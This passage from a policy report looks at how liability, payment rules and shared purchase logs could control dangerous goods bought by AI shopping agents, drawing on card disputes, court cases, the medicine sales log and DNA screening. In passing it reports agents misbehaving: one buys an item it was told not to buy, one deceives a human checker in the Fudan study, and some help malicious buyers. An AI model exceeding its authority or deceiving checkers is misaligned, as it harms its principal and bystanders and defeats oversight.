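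Nobody appears to have combined these parts into a working check for restricted goods bought by shopping agents. AP2's main specification has no licence or age check, though it lets developers add new limits to a mandate. The mandate would be an awkward place for a licence requirement, because the principal sets those limits and could leave it out. The requirement would be safer in the merchant's checkout, which AP2 also lets developers extend. The merchant could then refuse to complete the order until the buyer presents the licence.

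The technical work looks manageable. It is harder to get authorities to issue licences in a common format and sellers to identify every product that needs one. A government could start with a few specialist suppliers and one licence that it already issues on paper or plastic. It would then learn whether the check stops invalid orders, and how many legitimate buyers it turns away, before asking large marketplaces to adopt the check.

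## Who bears the loss

A signed mandate can show what a principal allowed an agent to buy, but someone still has to pay when a purchase goes wrong. Who pays affects safety, because a firm that loses money on a bad order has a reason to prevent more of them. Payment rules give banks and sellers strong reasons to prevent orders that a cardholder will dispute, but almost none to prevent a dangerous order that the cardholder wanted.

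### How a card dispute works

Suppose a cardholder finds a $40 payment that they don't recognise. A chargeback usually proceeds as follows:

1. The cardholder disputes the payment, and the issuer typically credits the $40 while it investigates.
2. If the issuer accepts the complaint, it takes the money back from the acquirer through the card network.
3. The acquirer takes the money from the seller, often with a fee.
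4. The seller can contest the chargeback with evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the two banks can't agree, the network decides.

The Green Sheet, a trade magazine for the payments industry, sorts traditional disputes into criminal fraud, merchant error and buyer's remorse. The seller usually bears the loss from online fraud. If the cardholder authenticated the payment through 3-D Secure, network rules generally shift liability to the issuer, which gives sellers an incentive to use the check.

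A similar rule already covers some agent fraud. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh, who leads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, says the issuer generally bears the fraud risk if the agent authenticates properly and pays with a correctly issued token. Suresh thinks disputes in which nobody committed fraud are harder.

### When the agent gets it wrong

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, leaving the shopper with an unwanted shirt. The agent provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has a valid order and the payment firm has a valid charge, and all three records may be accurate.

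Under US law, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Someone who gave an AI agent their card may have trouble showing that the agent had no apparent authority.

Debit cards come under Regulation E, which limits a customer's loss to $50 or $500 if they report an unauthorised transfer soon enough. But if a customer gives their card or login to someone who then overspends, the customer bears the loss until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. *Regulation and Compliance*, an online guide to agent payments, concludes that this exception already applies to software. That is uncertain, because the exception refers to a "person" and software isn't one. A bank could reply that a payment made by the customer's software is the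 customer's own payment.

Under the EU's PSD2, who bears the loss depends first on whether the customer consented to the payment. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that someone used the card doesn't by itself prove that the customer agreed. A grossly negligent customer can bear the whole loss, and a bank might argue that giving an agent a banking password was grossly negligent. But if the bank failed to require strong authentication, the customer pays nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

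| What the agent did | US credit card | US debit card | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the wrong item within its limits | Probably authorised; the buyer relies on the shop's returns policy | Probably authorised; the buyer relies on the shop's returns policy | Probably authorised; a consumer can cancel most online orders within 14 days |
| Exceeded its authority | Depends on whether the agent appeared to have authority | The customer probably bears the loss | The bank refunds the payment if the customer did not consent and was not grossly negligent |
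| Bought something because an attacker manipulated it | Unclear; a stronger case for a refund if the attacker took control | Unclear, because the customer gave the agent access | Depends on whether the customer approved the payment |

These readings of the law are likely but not settled. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments* identifies potential gaps in both US laws behind these protections, but the association did not call for immediate new regulation. Britain's competition regulator confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to purchases by agents, according to The Payments Association.

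### What American Express has promised

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, as Fortune (2026) reported. It was the first card network to do so. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets several conditions:

- The customer has a US credit card that American Express issued.
- The agent is registered and uses the company's developer kit.
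- The agent has sent American Express a purchase intent that the customer authenticated.
- The purchase differs from that intent.
- The customer has first tried to return the item, where possible.

The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. It may not apply if the request was subjective, such as for the "best" headphones or a "really nice" hotel. Many people talk to shopping assistants this way. An agent that types a card number into a shop's page without sending the customer's intent would not qualify either. The company still describes the protection as a future service and has not yet published its full terms or its list of registered agents.

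The protection for merchants is less clear. Musat, writing for the payments news site The Paypers, reported that American Express would protect merchants from chargebacks when a properly authenticated agent makes a mistake, and would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud. Suresh argues that the commitment covers the cardholder but leaves the merchant's share of such disputes unresolved.

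The promise could prevent some accidental purchases, because American Express would have a reason to reject agents that often make mistakes. But if an agent orders a hazardous chemical instead of a cleaning product and the seller won't take it back, the customer will still have the chemical after getting a refund.

### Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo

As of April 2026, Visa's core rules required identity verification and an approved token for agent payments, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons, while Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents. Mastercard acknowledges that it has more work to do on rules that can suit millions of merchants. Suresh writes that no liability shift for agent errors exists yet.

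Better records could help with these disputes. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, describes an agent that books the wrong flight while staying under its $500 limit. Visa's rules require firms to keep the customer's payment instructions, and to keep order confirmations for 120 days, but these records may not show how the agent interpreted the request. Suresh warns that issuers tend to side with the cardholder when there is no evidence of what the shopper authorised. A dishonest shopper could therefore blame the agent for a purchase they regret.

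EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications behind card payments, published a draft framework for agent payments on 1 September. EMVCo (2026) proposes "Intent Services", a shared way for payment firms to record and look up what a customer has authorised. For example, if an agent has $200 a month to spend across several shops, each order may be under the limit, but payment firms would need a shared record to check the total. EMVCo may also develop a marker to help issuers identify payments made by agents. The draft, which was open for comment until 30 September, doesn't decide who pays for a mistake.

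### Dangerous orders that nobody disputes

All these arrangements protect buyers, sellers and banks from losing money on a payment, but the harm from a dangerous purchase usually falls on someone who had no part in it. A malicious buyer won't dispute the charge, and the people injured have no way to dispute it themselves.

Suppose a $40 order in a regulated category has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100 per order, so a check that costs 50 cents and prevents half of it is worth $50 to society. But a seller that is liable only for chargebacks has no financial incentive to run the check, because it doesn't prevent any chargebacks.

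Making the seller liable for the harm changes this only if the seller can pay. A firm with $50,000 can't lose more than $50,000, however large the court's award.

| What the seller could lose in a disaster | Its expected loss per order | What the check saves it | Worth 50 cents to the seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond chargebacks | $0 | $0 | No |
| $50,000 | $0.50 | $0.25 | No |
| $1 million | $10 | $5 | Yes |
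| $10 million | $100 | $50 | Yes |

The odds in this example are almost certainly too high for most regulated goods, since they would mean ten disasters a year in a category with a million annual orders. But the check would still be worth its cost to society at much lower odds, down to about one disaster in 10 million orders.

The card networks' liability shift may even make a dangerous order more attractive to the seller, because a malicious buyer who authenticates their own payment poses unusually little financial risk to the seller.

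### The lawsuits against Amazon

A lawsuit can make a seller pay for an injury that the payment system does not cover. The main recent test of this concerns a lethal chemical that people bought on Amazon and used to end their lives. Halverson (2026) reported in The Seattle Times in February that relatives had filed at least ten lawsuits since 2022 over deaths in 28 families.

The families in the leading case allege that Amazon had known of such deaths since 2018, had no age check for the product and removed customer reviews that warned of the danger. Amazon asked the court to dismiss the claims, and a state appeals court agreed, holding that suicide broke the legal link between the sale and the death.

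The Washington Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 19 February 2026. Justice Whitener (2026) wrote in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* that Amazon has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm from selling the chemical. A jury must decide whether these deaths were foreseeable. Three weeks later, the Ninth Circuit revived a similar federal suit in *Nicolas McCarthy v. Amzn* (2026), holding that the families did not have to show that the product was defective. The judges expressed no view on whether the claims would succeed, and neither court found Amazon liable.

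Amazon argued that the ruling would expose retailers to liability after they heard of a single case of misuse. Bexis (2026), on a blog written from the perspective of companies that defend product lawsuits, objected that the buyers were strangers to Amazon and that only a ban could have prevented the deaths. Over-blocking is a real risk because the chemical has legitimate uses. But a seller could restrict sales without banning them, for example by selling only to verified laboratories and businesses. An age check alone would have done much less, since three of the four people in the leading case were adults.

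EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) reports that the privacy group told the court that Amazon's extensive customer data contradicted the company's claim that it could not know which customers were vulnerable. When an AI agent does the shopping, the agent provider holds some of that data instead of the marketplace.

Agents also make it harder to warn buyers. The families in the federal case say Amazon should have warned buyers about the chemical's effects. If an agent reads the product page and reports only that it has placed the order, the buyer may not see even a clear warning. A seller of dangerous goods would be safer sending the warning directly to the buyer and waiting for a reply.

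In the Amazon cases the buyers died, so the rulings don't establish what a seller owes a stranger whom a buyer attacks. A closer case involves a 17-year-old who bought ammunition online without an age check before killing ten people at a high school in Santa Fe, Texas, in 2018. Victims' families sued the seller, which settled in 2023 and agreed to verify buyers' ages.

### eBay and platform immunity

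A marketplace that only hosts other firms' listings is much harder to sue. In 2023 the US government sued eBay over at least 343,011 listings for devices that defeat vehicles' emission controls. The suit also covered at least 23,000 pesticides and 5,614 paint-removal products that contained a restricted chemical.

In *United States v. eBay Inc* (Merchant, 2024), the district judge dismissed the whole case. The judge held that a company must own or possess something to sell it under the emissions and pesticide laws, and eBay did neither. The claim about the restricted chemical was more plausible because that law also covers companies that help bring a product into commerce. But the claim failed under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content. The judge saw eBay's payment processing and automatic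 messages as neutral support that did not make the listings unlawful.

The government dropped its appeal in April 2025, so the dismissal of its suit against eBay stands, according to *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025), by the law firm Sidley. Four months later, the federal appeals court for the same region interpreted the immunity more narrowly in a case against another company, EZ Lynk. The judges refused to dismiss that case because the government had adequately alleged that EZ Lynk directly contributed to unlawful software (Sidley, 2025). A marketplace that designs or promotes a dangerous offer may therefore have less protection than one that only hosts it.

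Under this distinction, a marketplace that stocks a chemical in its own warehouse could face a greater legal risk than one that leaves storage and delivery to a small trader, even though the buyer may see nearly identical pages. The trader is also less likely than the marketplace to have $10 million to pay in damages.

A legal duty to check the buyer avoids some of these arguments. Federal law requires identity checks, records and reports for sales of pill presses, which drug dealers can use to make counterfeit tablets. In early 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice's *eBay to Pay $59 Million to Settle Controlled Substances Act Allegations* announced a settlement over thousands of these machines. eBay also agreed to strengthen its compliance programme. No court decided whether eBay was liable.

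The government did not have to connect each machine with a particular death. This greatly helps prevention, because a penalty for skipping a check can take effect before anyone gets hurt and can be small enough for the seller to pay.

The EU also protects online hosts if they remove illegal content once they know about it. The protection doesn't cover consumer-law claims if a marketplace leads an average shopper to believe that the marketplace itself supplies the product. An AI assistant that uses its own checkout and hides the seller's name might lose some protection this way.

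### Agency law and the agent provider

If a human assistant orders the wrong chemical, agency law helps decide who is responsible. An employer who gave the assistant authority, or led the seller to believe that the assistant had it, is generally bound by the order. Employers are also usually liable for injuries that their employees negligently cause at work.

US agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) advise against applying that law's rules directly to software. They would use the law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, such as AI agents that exceed their authority or serve someone else's interests. They want developers to train AI agents in the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes a principal.

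A perfectly loyal agent would help a malicious principal as readily as an honest one. Desai and Riedl rely on training in human values to stop agents from becoming tools for bad actors, but this safeguard often failed in the Fudan tests. Agency law also adds little for the victims, because a malicious principal is already responsible for an attack and will rarely be able to pay for the harm.

Victims may therefore turn to the agent provider. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A victim must still show that the company did something wrong, because the law doesn't create a new duty.

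The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and people injured by a defective product don't have to prove negligence. A victim would still have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The victim's case looks fairly strong if the agent went ahead with an order after its principal described a planned attack, but weak if it ordered a common chemical for a principal who gave no purpose.

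US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents with authority to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, Fortune reported. These records would help victims and investigators find out who knew what, but the bill doesn't expressly require linking them to the shop's and payment firm's records.

Banks and card networks are further removed from the harm. The US Supreme Court held in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use their ordinary services. A bank that approved an ordinary card payment without knowing what was being bought could make a similar argument, usually a fair one.

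### Strict liability, negligence or a safe harbour

Lawmakers can assign liability for this harm in several ways. Under strict liability, a seller pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it meets a published screening standard.

In the $40 example, the check leaves $50 of expected harm per order. The rules differ mainly in who bears that remainder.

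| Rule | Seller's reason to run the check | Price that covers its costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargebacks only | None | $40 | Victims bear all the harm |
| Strict liability | Saves $50 per order | $90.50 | Sellers may refuse honest buyers or be unable to pay |
| Negligence | Avoids liability for careless sales | $40.50 | Nobody knows exactly what a court will demand |
| Safe harbour | Earns protection from lawsuits | $40.50 | Sellers may do only what the standard requires |

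One advantage of strict liability is that a product's price reflects its danger. Some people would switch to a safer product, which may be what society wants. But a seller who earns $8 on a chemical order and faces $50 of expected liability will probably stop selling the chemical altogether, even to a university laboratory that gets far more than $50 of value from it. The seller has little reason to consider the laboratory's loss.

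Negligence fits the example well. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and 50 cents against $50 is an easy comparison. Real cases are harder because nobody knows the odds of harm. A jury that has just heard about a death may also overestimate how predictable it was.

A safe harbour makes the seller's duty clearer, and card payments offer some evidence that this kind of incentive works. In October 2015, US card networks made shops that could not read chips bear the loss from counterfeit cards. Visa reported that by the end of 2018, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76% at shops with chip readers. But much card fraud moved online, and a dangerous buyer could also move to a seller outside the scheme. Card networks could also measure the results because cardholders report fraud, whereas a regulator would have to test sellers with trial purchases.

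A safe harbour for regulated goods, with negligence liability for firms outside it, seems better than strict liability if the protection is limited in two ways. It should depend on what a seller's checks achieve, so a seller that collects a scanned licence but never confirms it with the licensing authority shouldn't qualify. It should also end when a seller ignores a specific warning, as the families say Amazon did for years. Agent providers need a separate standard, based on how they respond to what principals tell them.

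### Small sellers, honest buyers and insurance

The calculation should also include wrongful refusals. If the 50-cent check turns away 2% of honest buyers and each loses $20 of value, the refusals add 40 cents per order, for a total of 90 cents. That is still far below $50, but it would be too much if only one order in 20 million led to a disaster. Regulators should therefore require checks category by category and give rejected buyers a quick way to show that they qualify.

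A small seller may also pay much more than 50 cents per check. If the software costs $5,000 a year and the seller has 500 regulated orders, each check costs $10. Marketplaces could spread this cost by running one licence-checking service for all their traders. Exempting small sellers would be a mistake, because dangerous buyers would soon learn to buy from them.

Insurance could help victims when a seller can't pay, and an insurer might insist on proper checks before offering cover. But insurers need to estimate the risk. Suppose a seller has 2,000 regulated orders a year and already runs the check. If 1 in 100,000 orders would cause harm without the check, the seller's expected harm with it is still $100,000 a year, more than its $80,000 in sales, but if the odds are 1 in 10 million, the expected harm is only $1,000.

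The insurer couldn't easily use past claims to tell these sellers apart, because even the more dangerous one would cause a disaster only about once a century. It would have to inspect the checks each seller runs. If inspection is too expensive, the insurer may exclude the risk or charge every seller a similar premium, and a careful seller would save nothing on insurance by being careful.

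## Detecting purchases spread across sellers

Each seller knows only its own sales, so if one buyer places small orders with several sellers, the total may be alarming even though each order looks ordinary. An insurer could inspect every seller's checks and still miss this weakness.

People have always been able to shop around, but it takes effort. Each new shop means another search, another form and perhaps another account, and a person who is bored or nervous may give up. An agent does this work in minutes, and comparing shops is one of the main reasons people use agents.

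Most purchases that agents spread across sellers will be innocent. A school laboratory whose agent picks the cheapest supplier each month might use six companies in a year, and none of them would learn what the school normally buys. Sellers therefore know less about honest customers too, and a shared system would have to distinguish these customers from buyers who split their purchases to avoid detection.

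Two systems already try to detect purchases that human buyers spread across sellers. One counts sales of cold medicine across US pharmacies, and the other screens orders for synthetic DNA.

### The shared log of cold-medicine sales

Some cold and allergy medicines contain a methamphetamine precursor. In 2004, US states began requiring shops to keep these medicines behind the counter, check photo ID and record each sale. Congress added national rules in 2006, including daily and monthly limits for each customer. Pharmacists with paper logbooks could not enforce the limits well, because they could not see what a customer had bought at other shops.

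The National Precursor Log Exchange connects pharmacies' logbooks. The pharmacist enters the customer's details and the amount, and the system adds up that customer's purchases in every participating state. If the sale would break a legal limit, the pharmacist gets an alert to stop it. The medicines' manufacturers pay for the system, and had a commercial reason to, since the main alternative was to require a prescription.

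The US Government Accountability Office's *Drug Control* (2013) compared the two approaches. In 2011, when 11 states used the log, it recorded about 15.5 million purchases and blocked about 435,000 attempts, or one for every 36 purchases. GAO did not report how many of the blocked customers were involved with drugs.

Despite the blocks, police reported more "lab incidents", which GAO counted as discoveries of drug laboratories, dumped waste or equipment. In the three states that had used electronic tracking longest, incidents rose between 2007 and 2011 from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 114 to 1,006 in Oklahoma and from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee. A simpler way of making the drug spread during those years, so the numbers might have been higher without tracking.

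The log's main weakness is that it treats each identity document as a separate customer. It can stop one person from buying too much under one name, but it can't connect purchases that different people make for the same purpose or detect a false identity. In a Tennessee case involving false identities, the system blocked only one sale in nine months.

The prescription rule looked better, though the evidence is mixed. Oregon introduced the rule in 2006, and in GAO's statistical model it was associated with a fall of more than 90% in the rate of lab incidents after adjusting for other factors. Two earlier studies had not found this effect. Incidents also fell by 76% to 94% in the states around Oregon, none of which had the rule.

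Reported laboratory incidents in Mississippi fell by 66% after the state introduced a prescription rule in 2010. But they also fell by more than half in most neighbouring states, and federal cleanup money, which encourages police to report laboratories, ran out for much of 2011. Missouri offers a more persuasive comparison, because only some of its towns and counties required prescriptions. Incidents fell by nearly half in the south-east, where most of those places were, while the state's total rose by nearly 7%.

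The rule also made these medicines harder to get for people with colds. In Mississippi, recorded sales and prescriptions of them fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. People buying them to make illegal drugs are very unlikely to have accounted for the whole drop.

Drug Topics' *Pharmacy tracking has not slowed Tennessee meth production* (2014) reported that the state's comptroller found no significant fall in the illegal trade two years after Tennessee joined the national tracking log. Even so, Oregon and Mississippi both dropped their prescription rules in January 2022 and now rely on tracking. By then small local laboratories mattered less, because most of the methamphetamine in the United States came from large producers in Mexico.

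### What the log suggests about agents

Unlike a count of purchases, a prescription involves a person who asks whether the customer needs the product. An agent may deceive that person, though, as one did in the Fudan study.

State borders were another problem. Whenever Oregon police could trace the medicine found at a laboratory, it had come from a neighbouring state. Arkansas and Alabama responded by tying their rules to the state that issued the buyer's ID. An agent can buy from another state without travelling, so limits on online purchases should depend on the buyer's identity and the delivery address, not the seller's location.

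Blocking a sale can also make a suspect harder for police to find. Police in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that their older systems had let customers exceed the limit and then flagged them, which gave officers an offence to investigate. The national log blocks the sale, so the same customers never commit that offence. For a chemical that could kill many people, stopping the sale clearly matters more, but the system should also record the refused attempt and prompt a suspicious transaction report.

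### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA online for work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. A few sequences, which specialists call "sequences of concern," could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

Suppliers that follow good practice check both the product and the customer. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* explains that software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens. If it finds a match, the supplier has to establish that the customer has a legitimate reason to order the sequence. For longer sequences, the customer check costs about £0.95 an order, and cost is a major reason many suppliers don't screen.

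According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, current standards largely agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but ask for proof of legitimacy and intended use only when an order contains a sequence of concern. Most customers therefore never have to provide this proof, which might be a university post, a record of published research or a permit.

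This arrangement suits agent purchases fairly well. The sequence check examines the product itself, so a fluent agent gains nothing by writing a better explanation for the order. The customer check is more vulnerable. Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, point out that one person often orders for a whole laboratory, so the supplier may vet the buyer without vetting everyone who will use the DNA. Agents add another step between the supplier and the user.

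Seltzer and colleagues at MITRE, a research organisation, also found that US guidance defined sequences of concern vaguely and let suppliers certify themselves. Published compliance tests suggest that self-certification is not enough, because suppliers, including some that had committed to screening, have filled orders they should have questioned. The tests cover only how suppliers performed at the time, and some suppliers have since improved their software.

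Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, wants suppliers to screen much better by 2030. Its targets, set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers are lax. Anyone who tests shops with AI agents should take the same care, perhaps by publishing overall results and giving the shops' names only to regulators and the shops concerned.

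### The law on DNA screening

The United States replaced its 2024 screening framework on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, lists what those suppliers must do:

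- send orders to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers and screening services instead of relying on their own claims. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a buyer who breaks it can lose federal funding for up to five years. But it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, criticizes this gap in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

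A pending U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would close that gap and address purchases spread across suppliers. It would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States. Suppliers would have to be able to submit details of potentially dangerous orders to a central mechanism that looks for patterns across companies. The Commerce Department could run the mechanism or choose an independent organisation to do so. The bill also provides for tests at random intervals, and for damages of up to $750,000 from companies that break the rules.

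Support for such a law is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter whose signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA makers have a business reason to support a law, because it would impose the same costs on competitors that now skip the checks. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

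The EU has no common screening law yet. The European Commission says that national rules on screening differ or don't exist, and has proposed a Biotech Act to harmonise them. According to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines. In June 2026, ministers agreed their position on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing, as ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* reported. That directive doesn't contain the screening rules.

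Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt US screening standards to keep their American customers. A large marketplace could similarly get small traders to adopt a shared check by requiring it of anyone who sells regulated goods there.

### Finding patterns without exposing customers

Companies are reluctant to share orders because the orders reveal what their customers are working on. SecureDNA, a free screening service from a non-profit, uses cryptography to compare an order with its list of hazards without seeing the order in readable form. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* explains that the service could also detect related orders sent to different suppliers, and alert those suppliers or the police. Suppliers could then pause the orders and demand proof of authorisation.

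Detecting purchases spread across sellers would work only if enough suppliers used the same service. Its developers doubt that governments would share their records with one another, and hope that a neutral, private service will be easier to accept. That seems plausible, but detecting such patterns worldwide has not yet been demonstrated.

Seltzer and colleagues propose a network with a legal safe harbour, so that companies could share information without being punished for what it reveals. US airlines already share safety data this way. The network would collect as little data as possible and would need strong security and clear rules on who may use the data. It would also need protection from competition law, which normally discourages rivals from exchanging information about customers.

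### What a system for agent purchases would need

A shared system for regulated goods would need five things. Agent providers and card networks already have parts of some of them, but neither group appears to have published a system that adds up a buyer's purchases by product.

| Requirement | What agent providers have | What card networks have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable link to the principal | The account that instructs the agent | A card or token number; the issuer knows the name | One identifier that works across agents and cards |
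| Common product codes | Often the listing and the basket | Only the seller's line of trade | A shared code for each regulated product, with the amount |
| Cumulative limits | Budgets that the principal sets | Spending limits, mostly through issuers | Limits on quantity across all sellers |
| A body entitled to see the data | Access to their own users' orders | Access to payment data | A public body, or one that the law authorises |
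| Privacy protection | Each company's own policy | Little knowledge of what people buy | Common rules on access and deletion |

Of the things detection requires, a link between an agent and its principal, the person or company behind it, is the closest to existing. KYA identifiers could provide that link. Purchases would have to be counted by principal, because a count by agent would restart whenever the principal changed agents. Stripe may be better placed than any one agent provider to keep this count, because its wallet serves many agents, though it would still miss purchases made by other means.

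Barcodes alone can't match all purchases of the same chemical, because each brand's package has its own barcode. The medicine log avoids this problem by counting the weight of the precursor, regardless of brand. Sellers of other regulated goods would need a similar common measure.

Limits must also work when orders arrive together. If an agent orders the same product from two shops at the same moment, both may see the same unused allowance and approve the sale. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment system that reserves part of the allowance before it approves anything. Their company, ChainIT, designed it to control how much money an agent spends. The same technique could reserve a quantity of a chemical, although the transaction details they list include the payer, payee and amount but no product code.

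Suppose a school laboratory's agent orders a regulated product. The check could run as follows:

1. The seller sends the shared log a coded identifier for the school, the product code and the quantity.
2. The log reserves that quantity from the school's allowance.
3. It tells the seller to proceed or to contact the school, without revealing where else the school has shopped.
4. The seller completes or cancels the order, and the log updates the total.

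A separate body would hold the key that links the coded identifier to the school's name, and would use it only under conditions set by law. The log should cover only regulated categories, to protect privacy and limit false alarms. Large buyers such as universities would need higher allowances. For DNA, the Senate bill similarly allows faster reviews for institutions with a good record.

The legal authority is probably the hardest part to obtain. In the EU, the national contact points for explosives precursors would be natural candidates to keep a cumulative log, since they already receive reports of suspicious orders. But the log would have to record ordinary orders too, and legislators would have to decide that this is worthwhile for each category of goods.

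### How much several checks add

How well several imperfect checks work together depends on whether their failures are independent. If three checks each miss 20% of dangerous orders and fail independently, all three will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of those orders, or eight in every 1,000.

If the checks share a weakness that makes all three fail in 15% of cases, and each still misses 20% overall, then each misses about 5.9% of the remaining 85%. The share of orders that all three miss is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³, which is about 15%, or 150 orders in 1,000.

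| Arrangement | Dangerous orders missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One check | 200 |
| Three independent checks | 8 |
| Three checks with the shared weakness | About 150 |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | About 150 |
| The same three, plus an independent check that misses 20% | About 30 |
| The same three, plus an independent check that misses 50% | About 75 |

A fourth check with the same weakness catches almost no additional orders, while an independent check halves the number missed even if it works only half the time. The 15% figure is invented, but shared weaknesses are common in practice. For example, the pharmacist's ID check and the medicine log's limit both depend on the same document, so a convincing false ID gets past both.

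The same mistake could easily occur with agent purchases. Suppose a buyer's phone holds the licence, approves the mandate and authenticates the payment, and the shared log counts purchases under the same licence. Someone who takes control of the phone may then pass what appear to be four separate checks. A wrongly issued licence would cause a similar problem, because the log would accurately count purchases by someone who should not have been allowed to make any.

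The problem is worse when the principal is malicious. Payment authentication, the mandate and the fraud score all allow a purchase the cardholder wanted, so they will nearly always fail together, and the shared weakness will cover far more than 15% of cases.

Better combinations of checks use evidence from different sources, such as the quantity ordered, the licensing authority's records, a call to the business and the courier's check of the recipient's face. These checks aren't fully independent either, but a stolen phone wouldn't defeat all of them.

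Regulators can't find a shared weakness by auditing the checks separately. In both three-check examples, each check misses 20% when tested alone, so separate audits would give the same results whether the whole system missed 8 or 150 orders in 1,000. To tell the difference, regulators would need to follow test orders through the whole purchase and record which checks failed together.
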